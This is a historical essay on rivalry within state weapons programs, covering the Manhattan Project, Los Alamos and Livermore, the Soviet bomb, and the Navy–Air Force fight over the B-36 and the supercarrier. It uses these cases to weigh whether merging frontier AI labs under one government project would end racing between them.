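# Rival design bureaus and interservice competition inside state weapons programs

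## What competition inside a state program is, and why it matters for merging AI labs

Competition inside a state weapons program is rivalry between organizations that one government owns or pays for. For example, two armed services might each try to build the country's missile, or two Soviet rocket designers might compete for the order to build a moon rocket. This matters for artificial intelligence because several writers expect or want governments to put rival AI companies under one public authority, which might end the race between the companies or might only move it inside the government.

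The companies concerned are frontier AI labs, the few that build the most capable AI models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) defines frontier AI as broad-purpose models that took more computing power ("compute") to train than any before them and that may endanger national security. A frontier model needs so much compute that Belfield expects regulators to deal with only five to ten companies worldwide. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) names the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as the men racing hardest.

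The fullest form of merging AI labs is a single government-led project that absorbs a country's frontier labs. *IV. The Project*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, forecasts one in the United States. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose a looser arrangement that might replace two companies with two public agencies. The research group Forethought, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), expects a single project to reduce domestic racing, but notes that teams inside it could still race. The worry about any such race is that developers who fear being overtaken may neglect safety.

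People once had the same hope for armies and navies. In *Interservice Competition and the Political Roles of the Armed Services*, Huntington (1961) described the conventional wisdom that unification, perhaps even "the merger of the services into a single uniform", would cure quarrels between the services. He doubted this was right. The United States has not yet merged its AI labs, but states have been putting rivals under one owner since at least the 1940s, and the results are documented.

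### Who competes, and for what

In economists' terms, a program's principal is the authority that pays for it and can legally command it, and the agents are those who do the work. In Washington the principal is the president, or a defense secretary acting for the president, but Congress votes the money, so an American agent who loses an argument in the Pentagon can appeal to Congress. In Moscow the principal was the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, which from 1957 relied on a Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, its Russian initials) to coordinate weapons work across ministries.

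An armed service, such as the US Army, Navy or Air Force, has its own budget, weapons and missions. The official division of tasks among the services is called roles and missions, and officers fight over it because funding depends on it. The encyclopedia entry *Rivalry, Interservice* describes these fights as contests over "turf", which the services wage by lobbying in both peace and war. In the 1950s, for example, the Navy feared losing nuclear deterrence entirely to the Air Force, according to a 1996 article by the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky, summarized in The Wilson Quarterly's *Let 'Em Fight*.

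Ballistic missiles made such quarrels worse because no service had a traditional claim to them. A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes and then coasts along a high arc to its target, so an army could regard it as very long-range artillery and an air force could regard it as a bomber without a crew. Planners classified these missiles by range. An intermediate-range ballistic missile (IRBM) of the 1950s flew about 1,500 miles, so an American one had to be based on allied soil or at sea to threaten Moscow. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could reach one superpower from the other; later arms treaties set the minimum range at 5,500 kilometers, roughly 3,400 miles.

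The nearest Soviet equivalent of a weapons company was the design bureau, or OKB, a state organization that designed weapons or spacecraft under a chief designer. Acquisition Talk's *Was the Soviet aircraft industry marked by profit-motive capitalism?* (2021) quotes an account of the aircraft industry in which institutes, bureaus and factories all belonged to one ministry but ran separately. Rewards went to the people whose aircraft entered production, and some bureaus disappeared after a series of their designs failed to do so. Chief designers under Stalin also risked prison. Harrison's *The Market for Inventions*, a study of experimental Soviet aircraft engines, names several whom the regime imprisoned along with their teams.

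Two other kinds of agent recur. Scientists at weapons laboratories design warheads and need new assignments to keep their staff and their standing. Contractors are private companies that build to government order, and they mostly want the production run because it brings in most of the money.

A merger could remove some of the reasons frontier labs have to hurry. Belfield lists market competition, shareholders and finite cash. But the head of a merged project would still have to decide whose design gets the next large training run, who leads it and how many chips each team may use. These decisions look a lot like the ones that officers and chief designers fought over.

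### Two teams and one budget

Parallel development means deliberately funding two or more teams to meet the same need, in case one fails. Suppose a ministry wants a new rocket engine, and any one design has an even chance of working. If the ministry hires two teams to try different fuels, and their designs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for a single team. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* describes a version in which the manager keeps the approaches going until a clear choice is possible.

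Each additional team raises the chance of success by less. A third team would raise it to 87.5 percent, half the gain from the second team for the same 20 million. Nelson (1959) built a mathematical model for choosing the number of teams in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Nelson found that the case for parallel teams was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which approach was best and could build prototypes that cost little compared with the whole system. These conditions favor using parallel teams in the early stages of a program.

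If two departments of the ministry instead each hire a team without asking the other, and both teams build the same engine, any flaw that makes Team A fail will probably make Team B fail too. The ministry has then spent 40 million on a chance of success still close to 50 percent. This is duplication, in which two teams do the same work because nobody chose between them. Harrison quotes the director of a Soviet research institute who complained in May 1942 that ten engineers in one department had 26 research topics, some of which belonged in other organizations. The director said the topics existed because there were people to propose them.

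A ministry can start a race between its existing teams, without spending more, by changing the rule for who gets what. For example, it might announce that the first of two teams to run its engine on the test stand will receive the remaining 60 million, and that the other will close. Each team had planned a three-month endurance test to expose cracks that would otherwise appear in flight. If both run the test, neither falls behind, but if only one does, the other wins. Both are therefore tempted to skip it. If they do, the ministry gets its engine three months sooner, but with cracks that the test would have exposed.

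*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines an actor as racing when it acts mainly to reach AGI faster than others. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at any mental task.) By extension, an internal race is one in which teams under the same principal each hurry to finish, or to win selection, before the other. Disagreement, or even loathing, between two teams does not by itself make a race.

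Real programs shift between these arrangements. Insurance can turn into a race as selection approaches, and a finance official is likely to see duplication where the project manager sees insurance. The best way to tell which arrangement a program has is to ask whether the principal decided in advance to pay for both teams and set a point for choosing between them.

A merged AI project could well contain parallel development from its first day. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends a separate team for each line of safety research, because nobody yet knows which will work. The teams would meet regularly to discuss results and could merge around one promising approach. This arrangement doesn't force the teams to race, and whether they did would depend on what the winners stood to gain and what happened to the other teams.

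### Why one owner may not end the rivalry

The obvious remedy for the ministry in the engine example is to refuse to count an engine as finished until it has passed the endurance test. That works if officials know which test matters and can tell a thorough test from one done for show, but they often know less than the people they pay.

Harrison describes four camps of Soviet aircraft propulsion designers in the 1930s, committed to rockets, jet engines, steam turbines and better piston engines, each sure that it was right. Officials could not judge between them, so they tended to give nearly everyone a little money and no one enough. The designers competed even though the state owned everything, and Harrison (2004), in *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions*, calls this a quasi-market. Hastings-Woodhouse expects a similar gap in knowledge between leaders and technical teams in a government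 AI project, where the teams working directly with the models would learn of any danger first. If those teams were also racing each other, they would have a reason to delay reporting it.

Ignorance at the start also makes it hard to stop a project later. Harrison illustrates this with an example that draws on the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin. A project is expected to take two years at 100,000 rubles a year. It has a 25 percent chance of success, which would be worth 1 million rubles, so the official approves it because the expected value of 250,000 exceeds the cost of 200,000. After two years without a result, the designers ask for one more year. The official now puts the chance of success at only 20 percent. But the first 200,000 is already spent, so the choice is between closing the project and paying 100,000 for an expected 200,000. The expected surplus has doubled, from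 50,000 to 100,000, although the project looks worse than before. A rational official pays, even though a three-year project costing 300,000 would never have been approved.

Some Soviet designers began work without authorization, diverted resources from other tasks, and then used the early results to ask for official backing. When one level of government refused them, they appealed to the next.

They also had patrons. Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, who ran the Red Army's equipment procurement, sponsored the rocket engineers, and Mikhail Kaganovich, the head of the aircraft industry, protected the steam turbine engineers. A patron made a team harder to close but also tied its fate to his career. After the regime executed Tukhachevsky in 1937, it arrested several of the rocket specialists too. American officers have had safer sources of support, among which Sapolsky mentions Congress, military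 retirees, contractors and friendly reporters.

A government can still control competing design bureaus. According to Harrison, Stalin's government shut down the quasi-market for jet propulsion between 1944 and 1946, once the technical uncertainties had been resolved, and went back to giving direct orders. *The Missile Design Bureaux and Soviet Manned Space Policy 1953-1970* argues that a handful of top party leaders effectively controlled the manned space program throughout the 1960s, and that the chief designers lost influence over policy after 1960. If Harrison is right, an owner can end the competition once there is nothing more to learn from it. That would be harder in a merged AI project, where presumably no one would know which approach was best for most of the project's existence.

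### Three questions for every case

The histories of the bomb, the missile and the moon rocket differ in most respects, so it helps to put the same questions to each of them:

1. Did rivalry survive once one authority owned or paid for the whole effort?
2. Did the rivalry lead teams to hurry, or to cut testing?
3. Could the principal stop it?

Whether rivalry survived is usually the easiest question to settle. The better evidence is that teams withheld results from each other, lobbied against each other's designs, or kept working on a rejected design after the principal had chosen another. The existence of two separately named organizations proves little, since they may have divided the work amicably. Rivalry did not survive if the losing team's people and money moved to the winner and nobody reopened the decision.

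Haste is much harder to attribute to a domestic rival, because these programs usually had a foreign rival too. An engineer who skipped a test in 1958 may have been thinking of a competing bureau, the other superpower, or a date the leadership had picked for its own reasons. These pressures also reinforced each other. Harrison found that Soviet designers searched the foreign press for signs of progress abroad and used them to promote their own bids at home. The strongest evidence is a document from the time in which someone brings a date forward or skips a test and cites the domestic competitor as the reason. A comparison with a similar program that had no competitor is weaker but still useful. A count of explosions is nearly worthless by itself, because early rockets often failed anyway.

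Rivalry may also lead a team to test more, because it expects its rival to look for faults. Sapolsky argues for rivalry partly because one service will disclose weaknesses that another would prefer to hide.

Memoirs need to be read with care. Harrison suspects that inventors exaggerated the resistance they had overcome. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, observes that people explaining the failure of the N1, the Soviet moon rocket, kept returning to a clash between two chief designers, although management deadlock, technical limits and shortages had hampered the project from the beginning. Because a feud makes a better story than a shortage, accounts may overstate how much it explains.

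To judge whether the principal could stop the rivalry, we need to know whether it gave an order, whether the teams obeyed, how long that took and whether the same contest reappeared under another name. An order alone is not enough evidence. NASA's *Challenge to Apollo* records that when the Soviet official Leonid Smirnov told two bureaus in the 1960s to solve the problem of unifying their lunar spacecraft, the responsible minister set up yet another "working commission".

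It also matters whether the principal wanted the rivalry to end. Sapolsky argues that competing services give civilian leaders information and military allies they would otherwise lack, so a defense secretary may have good reasons to tolerate a quarrel. If the principal never tried to stop a race, we learn little about whether it could have. The informative cases are those in which the principal did try, whether the teams gave way or carried on.

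## Rival laboratories in the atomic bomb programs, 1942–1960s

The Manhattan Project, the US wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a single national AI project. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that a US commission recommended a similar program in 2024 to race to advanced AI, and that the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The Manhattan Project had one owner and, from September 1942, one head, the Army engineer Leslie Groves.

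### Several routes to one bomb

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium and behaves chemically like the rest, so it can be separated only by a weight difference of about one percent. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. In electromagnetic separation, a magnetic field bends the paths of the lighter charged uranium atoms more sharply. In thermal diffusion, a liquid uranium compound sits between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter molecules drift toward the hot wall and rise. A reactor turns ordinary uranium into plutonium, which chemists can then extract.

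Nobody knew in 1942 which method of producing fissile material would work on an industrial scale. Groves and his advisers decided on full-sized plants for gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and plutonium, and dropped the centrifuge method. They judged the methods largely by how soon each could deliver. A thermal diffusion plant would have been simple, with no moving parts, but they expected it to start up so slowly that it would not reach full production until early 1946, so they recommended only more research.

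Groves developed several ways of producing bomb material in parallel, on a huge scale, and never had to choose only one. By 1945 the uranium plants worked as a chain, each enriching the material a little before passing it on, while the reactors supplied plutonium for a second type of bomb. A team gained little if the plant it supplied failed, and this dependence probably did more than Groves's authority to limit conflict between the teams.

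The physicist Philip Abelson moved to the Naval Research Laboratory in June 1941, and the Navy, which wanted nuclear-powered submarines, gave him $100,000 to work on thermal diffusion, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. President Roosevelt then ordered that the bomb be an Army program and that the Navy stay out of the deliberations, according to an official account from OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office. Abelson's laboratory stayed open, and he continued his work in isolation from the Army's project and, in the view of the Naval Submarine League, in competition with it. In January 1944 the Navy began building him a pilot plant in Philadelphia.

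By then both of the Army's uranium methods were in trouble, and Abelson had results that could help. In an interview in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-50 Plant*, he recalled being told to bring a summary of his work to the balcony of the Warner Theatre at eight one evening. William Parsons met him there and took the news to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that was designing the bomb. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, wrote to Groves in late April 1944 to suggest a closer look at Abelson's work. Groves, who had not kept up with the Navy's progress, now authorized a thermal diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to supply slightly enriched uranium to the electromagnetic plant. Builders finished the diffusion plant in 69 days.

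So the president's order left the rival program running but cut off the flow of information from it. It is hard to say how much delay this caused, because in 1944 Groves needed thermal diffusion only as a first stage, a more modest job than the one his advisers had considered earlier. The method was also dangerous. That September, two workers died at the Philadelphia plant while trying to clear a clogged tube. The Army had already adopted Abelson's process by then, so wartime urgency is a likelier cause of the deaths than rivalry between the services.

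The main reason for the urgency was fear of a German bomb. According to the Department of Energy, that fear lasted until 1944, when an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos found how little the Germans had achieved. Work on the American bomb did not slow down. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project tested a plutonium bomb in July, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos once he learned that Germany had no bomb, but almost nobody followed him. The war with Japan still gave people a reason to finish.

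### How Los Alamos acquired a competitor

After the war the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the bomb program, and Los Alamos remained its only weapons design laboratory. Edward Teller, a physicist who had pressed for a hydrogen bomb since the war, thought the laboratory too slow. In 1950 he and his colleague John Wheeler wrote that Los Alamos might not be able to answer all the important questions and that a second laboratory at Princeton might have to do some of the work. Los Alamos director Norris Bradbury apparently suspected Teller of trying to create a competitor, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Bradbury also kept Teller from directing the engineering of Mike, the hydrogen device tested in 1952, a decision that the American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* calls entirely justified.

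When Teller failed to persuade the AEC, he appealed to the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy and to the Defense Department. He briefed the defense secretary in March 1952. Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020) credits David Griggs, then the Air Force's chief scientist, with getting him the meeting. By the end of the month, Teller had so many allies that the AEC concluded it would have to give way.

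Political pressure explains why the AEC agreed to a second laboratory, but not why it chose Livermore. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, gives much of the credit to Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, and considers the usual story of Teller and the Air Force against a complacent AEC incomplete. Lawrence already had a site at Livermore, California, a former naval air station where he was building a giant particle accelerator to make bomb materials. The machine was losing its purpose because prospectors had since found so much uranium in Colorado. He also had a group of young physicists who had done well measuring a bomb test in 1951. A small branch of an existing laboratory was much easier to accept than a new institution somewhere else. Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, had led the opposition to a second laboratory,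 and both later testified that the available people and site had helped to change their minds.

Livermore opened in September 1952 with 123 people and a projected budget of $600,000. Its first director, Herbert York, expected it mainly to support Los Alamos with measurements, and it had no precise written mission. Its designers started with ideas that Los Alamos had passed over. The bombs they tested in 1953 and 1954 had yields so far below expectation that some observers mocked them as "fizzles". Even so, by September 1954 the laboratory had well over a thousand staff, and its budget had doubled in a year to $14 million. Unlike Soviet aircraft bureaus, which could disappear after a run of failures, Livermore faced no threat of closure in its early years, so it had less reason to cut corners.

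In *Warhead politics*, a doctoral thesis on Livermore and Los Alamos, Sybil Francis traces the laboratories' different strategies to military demand, support in Congress for competition, Livermore's position as the second laboratory and an informal rule against duplicating each other's work. Since Livermore was not supposed to copy Los Alamos, it had to offer something different to justify its existence. Lawrence's recruits set out to design weapons radically different from those of Los Alamos, according to a press article reprinted in the Philosophy of Science Portal's *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011).

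Los Alamos and Livermore sometimes competed to design the same kind of weapon. In the 1950s each designed a "clean" hydrogen bomb, meaning one with less radioactive fallout. Livermore's weighed six tons and Los Alamos's more than eight, according to *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* from *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, and both were much too heavy for the missiles then being planned.

### The Polaris warhead

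Livermore's biggest success of the decade was the W47, the warhead for the Navy's submarine-launched Polaris missile. It is also the best case for testing whether rivalry between the laboratories made weapons less safe.

In July 1956, at a Navy-sponsored study, Teller said that a much lighter one-megaton warhead would be feasible within five years. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*, this committed the laboratory to something well beyond its proven capability, and Harold Brown, who was responsible for half of the design, was less than optimistic. Los Alamos took only a token part in the feasibility study that followed, and Livermore got the warhead assignment in August 1957. The missile was due in 1963. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and after some successful warhead tests the defense secretary moved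 the date up to October 1960.

The safety problem lay in the warhead's primary, the small fission bomb that sets off the rest. A primary contains conventional explosive, which has to detonate in a controlled way to compress the nuclear material. A warhead is "one-point safe" if it produces no nuclear yield when a fire or a fall sets off the explosive at a single point. Livermore had not managed to make the W47 one-point safe by design alone when the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1958, under a moratorium that lasted until 1961. Finding a safer design would have taken more tests, so the designers added a mechanical device to prevent a nuclear explosion until someone armed the warhead.

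The device protected against accidents, but chemical corrosion eventually kept it from fully arming many of the warheads that inspectors sampled. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, concluded that a large fraction of the W47s would have been duds and that the number was rising as the warheads aged. Popular accounts often put the share at about three quarters, but the report gives no percentage. Livermore finally replaced the primary with one it knew to be one-point safe, and tested the new design.

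A full trial in May 1962 had not revealed this fault. A submarine fired a Polaris missile from the stockpile toward Christmas Island, and its warhead exploded as intended. One success is weak evidence against a fault that affects only some warheads and gets worse over time.

If the competition did harm, it did so by encouraging a bold bid, not by leading a team to skip safety tests on a finished warhead. Teller's promise came from a young laboratory that needed to distinguish itself, and a more secure one might plausibly have offered the Navy something less ambitious. The promise won the assignment, and after August 1957 nobody else was building a W47. Miller and colleagues blame the moratorium for the mechanical device, but they had an interest in doing so as senior Livermore staff arguing against further limits on testing. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist whom members of Congress had asked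 for a separate opinion, examined 14 troubled designs in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* and was much less worried. He found the existing stockpile robust enough for the country to rebuild its warheads without explosive proof tests.

The government's moratorium ruled out the tests needed to make the W47 safer. This mattered so much because the government had also brought the missile's delivery date forward by about three years in response to Moscow. Had the missile still been due in 1963, Livermore could have waited for testing to resume in 1961 and fixed the primary before the submarines sailed, although nobody in 1958 could have known when the moratorium would end.

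Los Alamos and Livermore designs needed later nuclear tests to identify or resolve problems at similar rates. Among designs that entered the stockpile after 1958, six of Livermore's 16 (38 percent) and nine of Los Alamos's 25 (36 percent) needed such tests. Five of the nine Los Alamos designs had problems with one-point safety. Los Alamos also had a failure during the moratorium that was at least as bad as the W47's. In 1959, two accidents with the type of explosive used in its W52 warhead killed six people, so the designers switched to a safer explosive, relying on calculations and non-nuclear experiments. They were confident enough in the new version that they did not test it immediately when the moratorium ended. The W52 entered service in April 1962, and when Los Alamos did test it, the yield was only a fraction of what it should have been.

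These figures make it unlikely that being the "second lab" made Livermore's weapons much worse. They can't rule out that competition made both laboratories less careful, because after 1952 the United States had no laboratory working without competition to compare them with. Fetter (1992) adds in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing* that two thirds of stockpile problems were design errors, and that the laboratories found and resolved all of these within four years of first production. Most of the errors were in warheads from the late 1950s, when both laboratories were producing new types quickly, before the moratorium stopped them from testing. On balance, the moratorium and the Sputnik deadline explain the W47's defect better than rivalry does.

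The laboratories also looked for each other's mistakes, as Sapolsky says rival armed services do. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists reviewed a Los Alamos warhead, the W88, and advised against building it because they thought it unsafe. Washington Monthly reports that the Livermore scientists were wrong and that Los Alamos took their verdict as an insult. A merged laboratory would need another source of such criticism.

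### The Soviet project

The Soviet Union built its bomb with much less internal rivalry. Siddiqi describes a project with almost limitless state resources, close involvement of the security services and no real competition until at least the late 1950s. The abundance of resources may explain much of this, since teams that could get nearly anything they asked for had little reason to compete for it.

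The Soviet project moved quickly and took little care, even without a domestic rival. It tested a bomb in August 1949, only four years after Hiroshima, and its plutonium plant in the Urals was soon discharging radioactive waste into the Techa river, which villagers downstream used for drinking water. The pressure came from the American lead and from Stalin, and a single project was very effective at passing it on to its workers.

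In 1955 the Soviet government founded its second weapons laboratory, at what is now Snezhinsk in the Urals. This fits Siddiqi's dating of when competition began. Both superpowers had built their first bombs with one design laboratory each, and both chose to add a second within ten years of the war's end. The United States did so after a public agency lost a political fight. A Soviet counterpart to Teller had no Congress to appeal to, so American-style lobbying can't be the only reason states end up with two laboratories.

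Siddiqi warns against generalizing from the atomic project, as historians have often done, because it was an exception among large Soviet programs. Competition was much fiercer in the missile and space programs, which had several chief designers and a military customer with its own preferences.

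## The Navy and the Air Force fight over atomic bombing, 1945–1950

The United States built its first atomic bombs under a single Army general, but after the war two services wanted to deliver such weapons. Leaders of the Army's air arm, which had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, believed that strategic bombing had won the war. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Revolt of the Admirals*, the Navy had learned in the Pacific that aircraft carriers could strike targets ashore. The Navy's admirals feared that a separate air force would take their aircraft and that the Army would make the Marines redundant. Huntington points out that between the world wars, by contrast, the services had mostly struggled against civilian pacifists and economizers.

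### Unification without a merger

In July 1947 Congress passed the National Security Act, which created an independent Air Force and put it, the Army and the Navy under a new secretary of defense. The act's stated aim was to put the services under unified direction "but not to merge them", and each had its own secretary. A merged AI project would presumably go much further, so the quarrel that followed is better evidence about rivals who share a superior than about a full merger.

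The Navy's supporters in Congress had written guarantees for naval aviation and the Marines into the act. At the same time, President Truman issued an order assigning missions to the services, with wording that the Navy liked less. James Forrestal, the first defense secretary and a former secretary of the Navy, soon found that he needed more authority and staff than the act gave him, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The Formative Years, 1947-1950*.

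In March 1948 Forrestal took the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers of the services, to Key West, Florida, to settle each service's roles and missions. They agreed that the Army would have primary responsibility for war on land, the Navy for war at sea and the Marines for amphibious landings. The Air Force would handle strategic air warfare, meaning attacks on an enemy's industry and other sources of strength, along with air defense of the United States and air support for troops.

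The agreement also let one service help with another's primary task, which left much open to dispute. The Navy promised not to build a strategic air force, and in return it could attack any target, even far inland, that threatened its work at sea. The chiefs also accepted that the Navy's own needs and its possible contribution to strategic bombing might together justify a large new carrier.

Within weeks the two services were arguing over who should control the atomic bombs. Forrestal reconvened the chiefs in August at Newport, Rhode Island, where they agreed that the Air Force's primary responsibility did not entitle it to keep the Navy away from atomic weapons. The Navy accepted temporary Air Force control of the organization that handled and assembled the weapons.

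### Why the atomic mission decided budgets

For the fiscal year that began in July 1949, the services asked for about $29 billion. Truman set a ceiling of $14.4 billion, so one service could gain only at the expense of the others. The chiefs allotted about $5.0 billion to the Air Force, $4.8 billion to the Army and $4.6 billion to the Navy. The Air Force had 59 groups, its main combat units, and wanted 70, but had to shrink to 48.

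Atomic bombing gave a service its strongest claim to this money. The United States could not afford to match the Soviet army, and strategic air power seemed to offer security for less money. According to the Air Force history *Postwar Bombers*, both services had long understood that whichever held the atomic mission would eventually get a larger share of the budget.

The Navy's particular problem was that its likely enemy had hardly any surface fleet. In 1947 the United States had 4 million of the world's 7 million tons of warships, and the Soviet Union had less than 1 million. One Air Force general mocked the idea of keeping "a five-ocean navy to fight a no-ocean opponent". Soviet submarines were a more serious threat, but hunting them did not obviously require bigger carriers.

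### The bomber and the carrier

The Air Force's candidate was the B-36, a huge bomber with six piston engines. The Army had ordered its development in 1941, when planners feared that Britain might fall and American bombers would have to reach Germany from the United States. They asked for a range of 10,000 miles and a combat radius of 4,000 miles with 10,000 pounds of bombs.

Some of the B-36's early critics were in the Air Force itself. In December 1946 General George Kenney, who ran Strategic Air Command, the long-range bomber force, wanted to cut the order from 100 aircraft to a few for testing. He thought the bomber was too slow, with a useful range of only 6,500 miles and poor protection for its fuel. The program came close to cancellation six times. It survived in June 1948 partly because the Soviet Union began to blockade West Berlin just as Air Force leaders were deciding what to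 do.

Later tests went better. In December 1948 a B-36 flew more than 8,000 miles from Texas to Hawaii and back without landing, and dropped a 10,000-pound load near Hawaii. Another averaged 319 miles per hour on a long flight at 40,000 feet. Kenney's successor, Curtis LeMay, then persuaded the Air Force to cancel other aircraft and buy more B-36s. The Air Force proposed to spend $172 million on 39 additional bombers and on improvements to those already ordered. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a B-36 at $3.6 million.

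The Navy's candidate was the *United States*, a 65,000-ton "supercarrier" with a completely flat deck for aircraft weighing up to 100,000 pounds. The ship would cost about $190 million without its aircraft, roughly the price of fifty B-36s. Its task force needed 39 other ships, which brought the total construction cost to $1.265 billion.

In early 1949 the Navy could barely deliver an atomic bomb. The standard bomb, a descendant of the one dropped on Nagasaki, weighed about 10,000 pounds and was five feet wide, too wide for any naval aircraft. The Navy had adapted a patrol plane, the P2V Neptune, to carry the slimmer Hiroshima type, but in mid-1948 the country had parts for only two bombs of that type, compared with about fifty of the wider one. A Neptune could take off from the Navy's three largest carriers with the help of rockets, but nobody ever tried to land one on a carrier, so its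 crew would have had to find an airfield or abandon the plane.

The Navy expected to have a better bomber, the AJ-1 Savage, on its existing carriers by the beginning of 1950. This weakened the argument that it needed a supercarrier to carry atomic bombs. Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington also objected that a naval role would create pressure for smaller bombs, which used scarce nuclear material less efficiently.

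### Cancellation and the anonymous document

Louis Johnson replaced Forrestal in March 1949 and set about saving money. On April 15 he asked the chiefs and the retired General Dwight Eisenhower whether to finish the carrier. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the Navy, said it was essential for improving the fleet. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, said it would duplicate land-based bombers and be easier to attack. General Omar Bradley of the Army also opposed it, although the Army had supported the ship a year earlier. Eisenhower agreed with Vandenberg and Bradley.

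On April 23, five days after the builders laid the keel, Johnson cleared the decision with Truman and ordered work to stop. He had not consulted Navy Secretary John Sullivan, who resigned in protest.

Around the same time, an unsigned document began to circulate in Washington. It alleged that corruption explained the B-36 purchases, and named Johnson, who had once been a director of the company that made the bomber. It also claimed that Symington was planning to run a new aircraft conglomerate that would include executives from the same company. A congressman repeated the charges in the House of Representatives, and the House Armed Services Committee opened hearings on August 9.

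The charges collapsed within weeks. The document's author turned out to be Cedric Worth, a civilian assistant to the Navy's under secretary. He had help from a commander in Op-23, a Navy office collecting material against the B-36, and from an aircraft manufacturer who had lost a contract when the Air Force moved money to the bomber. The committee found no evidence of corruption and recommended that the Navy dismiss Worth. The Navy had already damaged its credibility by the time the hearings turned to strategy in October.

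### Could the B-36 get through?

Naval witnesses testified that fighters could intercept the B-36 even at 40,000 feet, and that the Air Force had no escort fighter with enough range to protect it. Vice Admiral Arthur Radford called the bomber "a billion-dollar blunder", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Battle of the B-36* (1996). He also doubted that an "atomic blitz" would deter or win a war.

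The Air Force replied that speed and altitude would protect the B-36, especially once it had extra jet engines. Kenney now supported the bomber, and LeMay said he expected to be in the first plane if he had to order an attack. Symington cited purchasing figures for fiscal years 1949 to 1951 to answer the complaint that the Air Force relied too heavily on the B-36. The bomber made up 2.9 percent of the aircraft bought, though 16.3 percent of the cost.

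Both services had a stake in the dispute. The Navy called strategic bombing unsound and perhaps immoral while asking for a ship that, by Denfeld's description, could launch aircraft carrying the heaviest atomic bomb. One naval witness said that if an atomic bomb exploded at one end of a runway at Washington's airport, a person standing unprotected at the other end could escape serious injury.

The best contemporary assessment of the planned bomber offensive against the Soviet Union came from the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group. The chiefs had agreed in principle at Newport to create this technical body because neither service trusted the other's figures. In January 1950 the group briefed Truman, estimating that 30 to 50 percent of the bombers would be lost and that shortages of bases, fuel and transport would prevent the offensive from being carried out at full scale. The B-36 was as likely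 to get through as the older medium bombers, but it could reach distant targets from North America. When Johnson remarked that the group had found the B-36 a good plane, Truman reportedly snapped that it had found just the opposite.

The Navy was therefore largely right about the bomber's vulnerability, although the estimate was uncertain because nobody knew much about Soviet air defenses. The B-36 never flew in combat, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Convair B-36J Peacemaker*. The findings did not vindicate the supercarrier either. They suggested that strategic bombing needed more money and better preparation, a conclusion both services could use in their favor.

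Rivalry helped bring this weakness to the president's attention. Early in 1949 Denfeld objected to Air Force plans, arguing that intelligence about Soviet defenses was poor, and a joint intelligence report largely supported him. In April Truman's naval aide urged him to look at alternatives and suggested an evaluation of the bombing plans, which Truman requested the next day. Sapolsky expects this benefit from rivalry, but the services also disagreed over what tests to run, which helped delay the start of the study until September. By the time the study group reported, Johnson had cancelled the carrier and Truman had released money for more B-36s.

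It is harder to show that rivalry made either service hurry. The Air Force bought bombers before anyone knew whether they could get past enemy air defenses, but the budget cut and the Berlin crisis are enough to explain this. The Neptune looks more like a rushed response to the Air Force, since the Navy was preparing atomic missions with an aircraft that could not return to its ship.

### The admirals lose

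Denfeld testified last for the Navy, on October 13. He avoided attacking the B-36 directly but endorsed the earlier officers' broad conclusions, against the wishes of the new Navy secretary, Francis Matthews. Bradley, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, accused the Navy of "open rebellion against the civilian control". The press called the affair the "revolt of the admirals".

On October 27 Matthews obtained Truman's permission to remove Denfeld. The new head of the Navy, Forrest Sherman, closed Op-23. Matthews also struck Op-23's chief, Captain Arleigh Burke, from the promotion list, but Burke was back on it by the end of December. In the committee's final report, 23 members called Denfeld's removal a reprisal for his testimony, while eight found too little evidence for that. The committee criticized the way Johnson had cancelled the carrier but did not ask him to revive it.

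### How the Navy kept an atomic role

Johnson was able to stop the carrier in a day because he controlled the money and the shipyard had barely begun work. But nobody ordered the Navy out of atomic bombing, and the Key West and Newport agreements still allowed it a part. Two months after the cancellation, Johnson announced that he was requesting $80 million to modernize two older carriers so that they could launch heavier aircraft. The Navy therefore did not have to defy him to keep competing, because it shifted its ambitions to other weapons, some of which he funded.

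By the early 1950s, carriers were going to sea with AJ-1 aircraft armed with nuclear bombs, as Friedman, Preble and Fay note in *The End of Overkill?* (2013). The AJ-1s had much less range and carried fewer weapons than the Air Force's bombers, so the Navy's role remained secondary.

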